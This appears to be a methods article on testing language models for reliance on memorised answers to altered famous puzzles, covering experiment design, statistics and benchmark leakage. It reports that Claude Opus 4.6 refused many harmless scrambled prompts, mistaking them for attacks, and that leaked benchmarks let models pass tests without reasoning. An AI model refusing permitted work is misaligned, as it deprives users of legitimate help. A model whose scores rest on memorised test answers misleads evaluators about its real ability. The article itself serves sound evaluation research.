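| Neutral edit | 105 people take a turn | 10 open |

The neutral edit changes the same number as the alteration does, but people 101 to 105 have no lockers to change, so the answer is still 10.

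If a model solves the version with the librarians, a wrong answer to the altered version can't be due to inability. The neutral edit tests whether any small change to a familiar text causes errors. A model under template capture should get this version right, because the old answer still holds. A wrong answer may mean that the model is sensitive to edits in general, or that it has learned to treat small changes to famous puzzles as signs of a trick.

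A fifth version, the original puzzle in the librarians' setting, would show how much the new wording alone lowers scores. Changes like this can make a problem harder even for people. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition in which students work out a language's rules from examples. They swapped the language's letters but kept every relationship that the solution needs. In Turkish, for example, the vowel in a suffix depends on the vowel before it, so they swapped vowels only in matching pairs. The best model's score fell from about 0.59 to 0.48. When 172 people tried either the plain or the disguised form of six easier problems, those given the disguised form scored 5.7 points lower. Reasoning models' scores fell by 5.8 points on the same six problems, about as much as people's.

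Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, found a much larger drop in performance with the Einstein puzzle, in which clues about five houses reveal who lives where. GPT-4o filled in the original puzzle's grid almost perfectly, but did little better than random guessing when new categories replaced all five familiar ones. The logic had not changed, so the model had apparently been recalling a correct stored answer that the new wording no longer prompted.

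The stored answer is wrong for an altered puzzle, so rewording the puzzle should improve the model's score. If rewording lowers a model's score on the original puzzles and raises it on the altered ones, that is stronger evidence of template capture than either result alone, because wording that was simply harder or clearer should move both scores in the same direction. A strong model may solve the originals in any wording, in which case only the improvement on altered puzzles will appear.

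### Choosing and checking the items

The original puzzles should have answers that can take many values. On a yes-or-no question, every wrong answer to the altered version is the old answer, so template capture can't be distinguished from any other error.

The researcher should write all the edits before any model sees them, and choose which to keep without regard to how models perform on them. Malek and colleagues' writers kept edits that models failed, which probably exaggerated the effect. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) recommends fixing the set of changes before scoring, then reporting the difference in scores between the standard and changed items, with its uncertainty.

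A test needs more than one set of numbers per puzzle, because a model can be right with one set and wrong with another. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem called Alice in Wonderland, which asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. In 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Models that failed could usually answer easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, so they could handle the arithmetic.

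Results for DeepSeek-R1 and several other reasoning models also varied widely on a version about friends, though those for o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be steadier, but a researcher can't assume so. If the altered and re-dressed versions used different numbers, this variation could be mistaken for template capture. Each puzzle therefore needs several alterations (two, three or four people at the lockers, for instance), with the same numbers in both settings.

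People should then solve the items without seeing the intended answers. Each person should get only one version of a puzzle, because seeing the original first could create a mental set. Items on which people disagree should be rewritten or removed. A second group should provide the human baseline, so that it isn't inflated like the one in CORE-100. Some of this group should know the original puzzles well, so that their errors show whether the old answer misleads people too.

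In a separate conversation, the researcher should test whether the model knows each original by having it complete the text from its opening and give the answer. The researcher could also remove information needed to solve the puzzle, as Khouja and colleagues did with the language problems. GPT-4o still got 8% of the plain questions right, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. In some cases it translated from a language it knew, such as Welsh. With the lockers, the researcher could leave out how many people take a turn. A model that still answers 10 has supplied the missing number from memory. Losses on altered puzzles should be greatest where the model knows the original, as with the riddles.

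### Running the models

Each attempt should start a new conversation, with web search off, and the prompt should not name the puzzle or mention that anything has changed. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows that naming an experiment can greatly change a model's answers. The paper repeats classic psychology experiments on language models, including Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which a person judges the length of a line after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described a routine task, but followed it 83.3% of the time when the prompt called the task a replication of Asch's experiment. The answers of two Llama models hardly changed.

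Bose also replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols. When Llama 3.3 70B was told the experiment's name and instructed to value group harmony, its conformity fell from 46.2% on the lines to 3.8% on the symbols. This looks like recall of the famous version, although Bose tried only one new task and its difficulty may have differed. New content increased the effect in another experiment, which tested whether models, like people, choose a safe option more often when a choice is described in terms of gains than in terms of losses. When told the experiment's name, gpt-oss-120B showed a gap between the two descriptions of 62 points on the textbook scenario and 79 on an invented one. A model can evidently apply a learned response to unfamiliar material, so failing a puzzle with new surface details doesn't rule out template capture.

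The re-dressed version should be written in ordinary prose. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 reversible changes to AIME problems, such as reversing the words or winding the text through a grid, and usually told the models how to undo them. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two open-weight models. Those two larger drops are weak evidence about mathematical ability, because the models also had to unscramble the text. All the models did fairly well when only words were replaced. Layout affected even Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose accuracy on the 2024 problems was 99% when the text snaked horizontally through the grid and 65% when it snaked vertically.

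In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training caused it to misclassify them as attacks. Refusals, wrong answers and responses that run out of tokens are different failures, so a test needs to count each separately. Bose's program at first recorded refusals as unreadable output because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model had written curly ones.

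Golikov and colleagues ran each problem 8 or 16 times, depending on the model, and Nezhurina and colleagues used at least 30 attempts. For a set of 60 puzzles, ten runs per version is a reasonable minimum. A program should mark the answers where possible. If a model marks them, it should receive only the question, the correct answer and the response, because the car-wash grader graded badly when its input also included what the question was testing.

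### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher tests one model on 60 unrelated puzzles, using one alteration of each to keep the arithmetic simple, and counts an item as right if at least six of ten attempts are correct. The model gets 54 of the originals right, 52 of the neutral edits, 33 of the altered puzzles and 51 of the re-dressed ones. It gets only two fewer neutral edits right than originals, so small changes in general have little effect on its accuracy.

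| | Re-dressed right | Re-dressed wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered right | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| Altered wrong | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| Total | 51 | 9 | 60 |

McNemar's test compares two results for the same items. It ignores the 36 puzzles on which both versions had the same outcome and looks at the other 24. If the wording made no difference, about half of these should be right only when altered and half only when re-dressed. The actual split is b = 21 right only when re-dressed and c = 3 right only when altered:

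χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|21 − 3| − 1)² / (21 + 3) = 17² / 24 = 12.0

Subtracting 1 is the continuity correction, which makes the test slightly more cautious to account for the counts being whole numbers. If there were no real difference, a value of 12.0 or more would occur about once in 2,000 tests. An exact calculation, which is safer with only 24 items, gives p = 0.0003. The re-dressed score is 30 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 44 points.

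The result shows that the model did better with the new wording, and that most of its failures on the altered puzzles weren't due to inability. It doesn't show why the familiar wording hurt the model's performance. The librarians' version might be clearer, and the human scores and the re-dressed originals would help to check this. The test also assumes that the puzzles are independent, which ReasoningTrap's are not, because many of them are variations on a few ideas.

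Repeated runs don't solve that problem. If the researcher counted all ten attempts at each puzzle as separate items and the same pattern held, b would be 210 and c would be 30. The formula would then give 179² / 240 = 133.5, even though no puzzles had been added. Repeated runs make each puzzle's result more reliable, but the sample is still 60 puzzles.

The next step is to read the 27 wrong answers to the altered puzzles. Suppose 22 of them repeat the original's answer. If the model's mistakes were spread evenly over ten plausible wrong numbers, only about three would match. The model also failed the re-dressed version of 6 of the 27 puzzles, so at least 16 of the 22 matches must come from puzzles it solved in the new wording. Those 16 puzzles, or 27% of the set, are a cautious estimate of how often template capture determined the answer.

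The old answer may be a tempting mistake for anyone, so the case for recall is weaker if people also give it often or if it appears in most of the nine errors on the re-dressed puzzles. The other five errors on the altered puzzles may also include capture, because a model can apply the old method to the new numbers and get a result that matches neither the old answer nor the correct one, as when Luchins's formula gave 42 on the extinction problem. The researcher should work out these results in advance and count them separately. A model can also be captured and still answer correctly, as o1 did on the chameleon puzzle, so someone should read a sample of the 33 correct answers.

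Each of the 22 repeated answers could mean that the model missed the edit, took it for a mistake, or understood it and still gave the original answer. A second round could add a statement that the puzzle is correct as written. A large improvement would suggest that the model had been correcting the edits as mistakes, though the statement could also help by making the model read more carefully. Adding the statement to the original puzzles and the neutral edits would show whether it makes the model's answers pedantic, as happened in RoR-Bench.

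### When the altered answer becomes familiar

A set of altered puzzles measures template capture only while its answers are unfamiliar to the model. Once researchers publish the set, copies can reach a model's training data through papers, code repositories and online discussions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, given a question from an ordinary test, answered it and then wrote out the next questions in order, with their options and correct answers.

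Developers try to filter out such material, but removing exact copies is not enough. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, partial solutions, discussions and text written by other models can remain and still lead to the answer. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) that it searched its own data and found test problems translated into other languages or given new numbers. One was a widely shared puzzle about a short trip, with 50 metres in place of 500. This puzzle may be a version of the car-wash question.

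NVIDIA removed these items before training. In trials on two tests with deliberately disguised questions, its filter caught 93% to 97% of paraphrases, but only 65% to 74% of questions rewritten in more general terms. The filter searched for matches to 30 benchmarks, none of which is a published collection of altered puzzles, so it did not check for those collections.

Nezhurina and colleagues found possible signs of such a leak. They released the Alice problem in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out that June, solved nearly every variation. It also succeeded when Bob replaced Alice, but did badly on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the published problem. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on most variations, but it still failed the unpublished one.

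The experiment shows that training on the problem can produce this pattern. It doesn't establish that Claude had seen the problem, because only a few weeks separated the two releases. The unpublished version may also have been harder, despite its similar structure.

A model that has seen the altered locker puzzle may learn "two people, 50 lockers" as a new template. It would then pass the test without working out the answer, and its score would look like better reasoning. One way to check is to alter the puzzle again. If three people take a turn, 49 lockers end up open, and a model that answers 50 has probably recalled the first alteration. A model with the new template may also start answering 50 to the originals and neutral edits, so those can reveal the same problem.

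### Private, generated and fresh items

Keeping the items private stops a model from learning them directly, but Angulo and colleagues argue that it stops little else, because an item's source material or general pattern may still be public. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested how much the general pattern helps. They took 250 problems from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, and trained three small models on a mixture that included reworded versions of half of them. Accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than in models trained without the reworded problems. For one of the models, Olmo 3, scores on a different set of detective stories stayed flat, but they were close to chance anyway.

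A researcher who publishes half of a set and keeps half private may therefore find that the private half becomes easier too. Outsiders also can't check a private answer key, which is a serious drawback because many altered puzzles have turned out to have faulty answers. Anyone who tests a commercial model also has to send the items to its developer.

A program can easily generate new items and calculate their answers, but if the items all follow one pattern, models can learn that pattern too. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with school mathematics. A model that has seen three questions of one kind may have to reason about the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by something like muscle memory. A generated set also leaks into training data like any other once it is fixed and published. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5%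 of ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, in data used to train Olmo 3. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

Tests for template capture work best with new edits of famous problems. The original should be public, since the test depends on the model's familiarity with it, and only the edit has to be new. But writing and checking new edits for every round takes time and makes scores from different years harder to compare.

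As a further control, a researcher could make the same kinds of edits to puzzles posted before and after a model's training ended. The model can't have memorised the later puzzles, so if template capture is the cause, the edits should reduce accuracy less on those. The *PUZZLING-BENCH* collection includes each puzzle's posting date, and its source website added more than a thousand puzzles with accepted answers in each year from 2021 to 2025. Few of the site's puzzles are as famous as the river crossing, though, so the effect might be hard to detect.

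Researchers can write new edits of famous puzzles for each round, generate several sets of numbers for each edit, and keep everything private until testing ends. They can then publish the items and responses so that others can check them. A few published edits should stay in later rounds. If a new model does much better on those than on equally difficult unpublished ones, it has probably learned the published answers.
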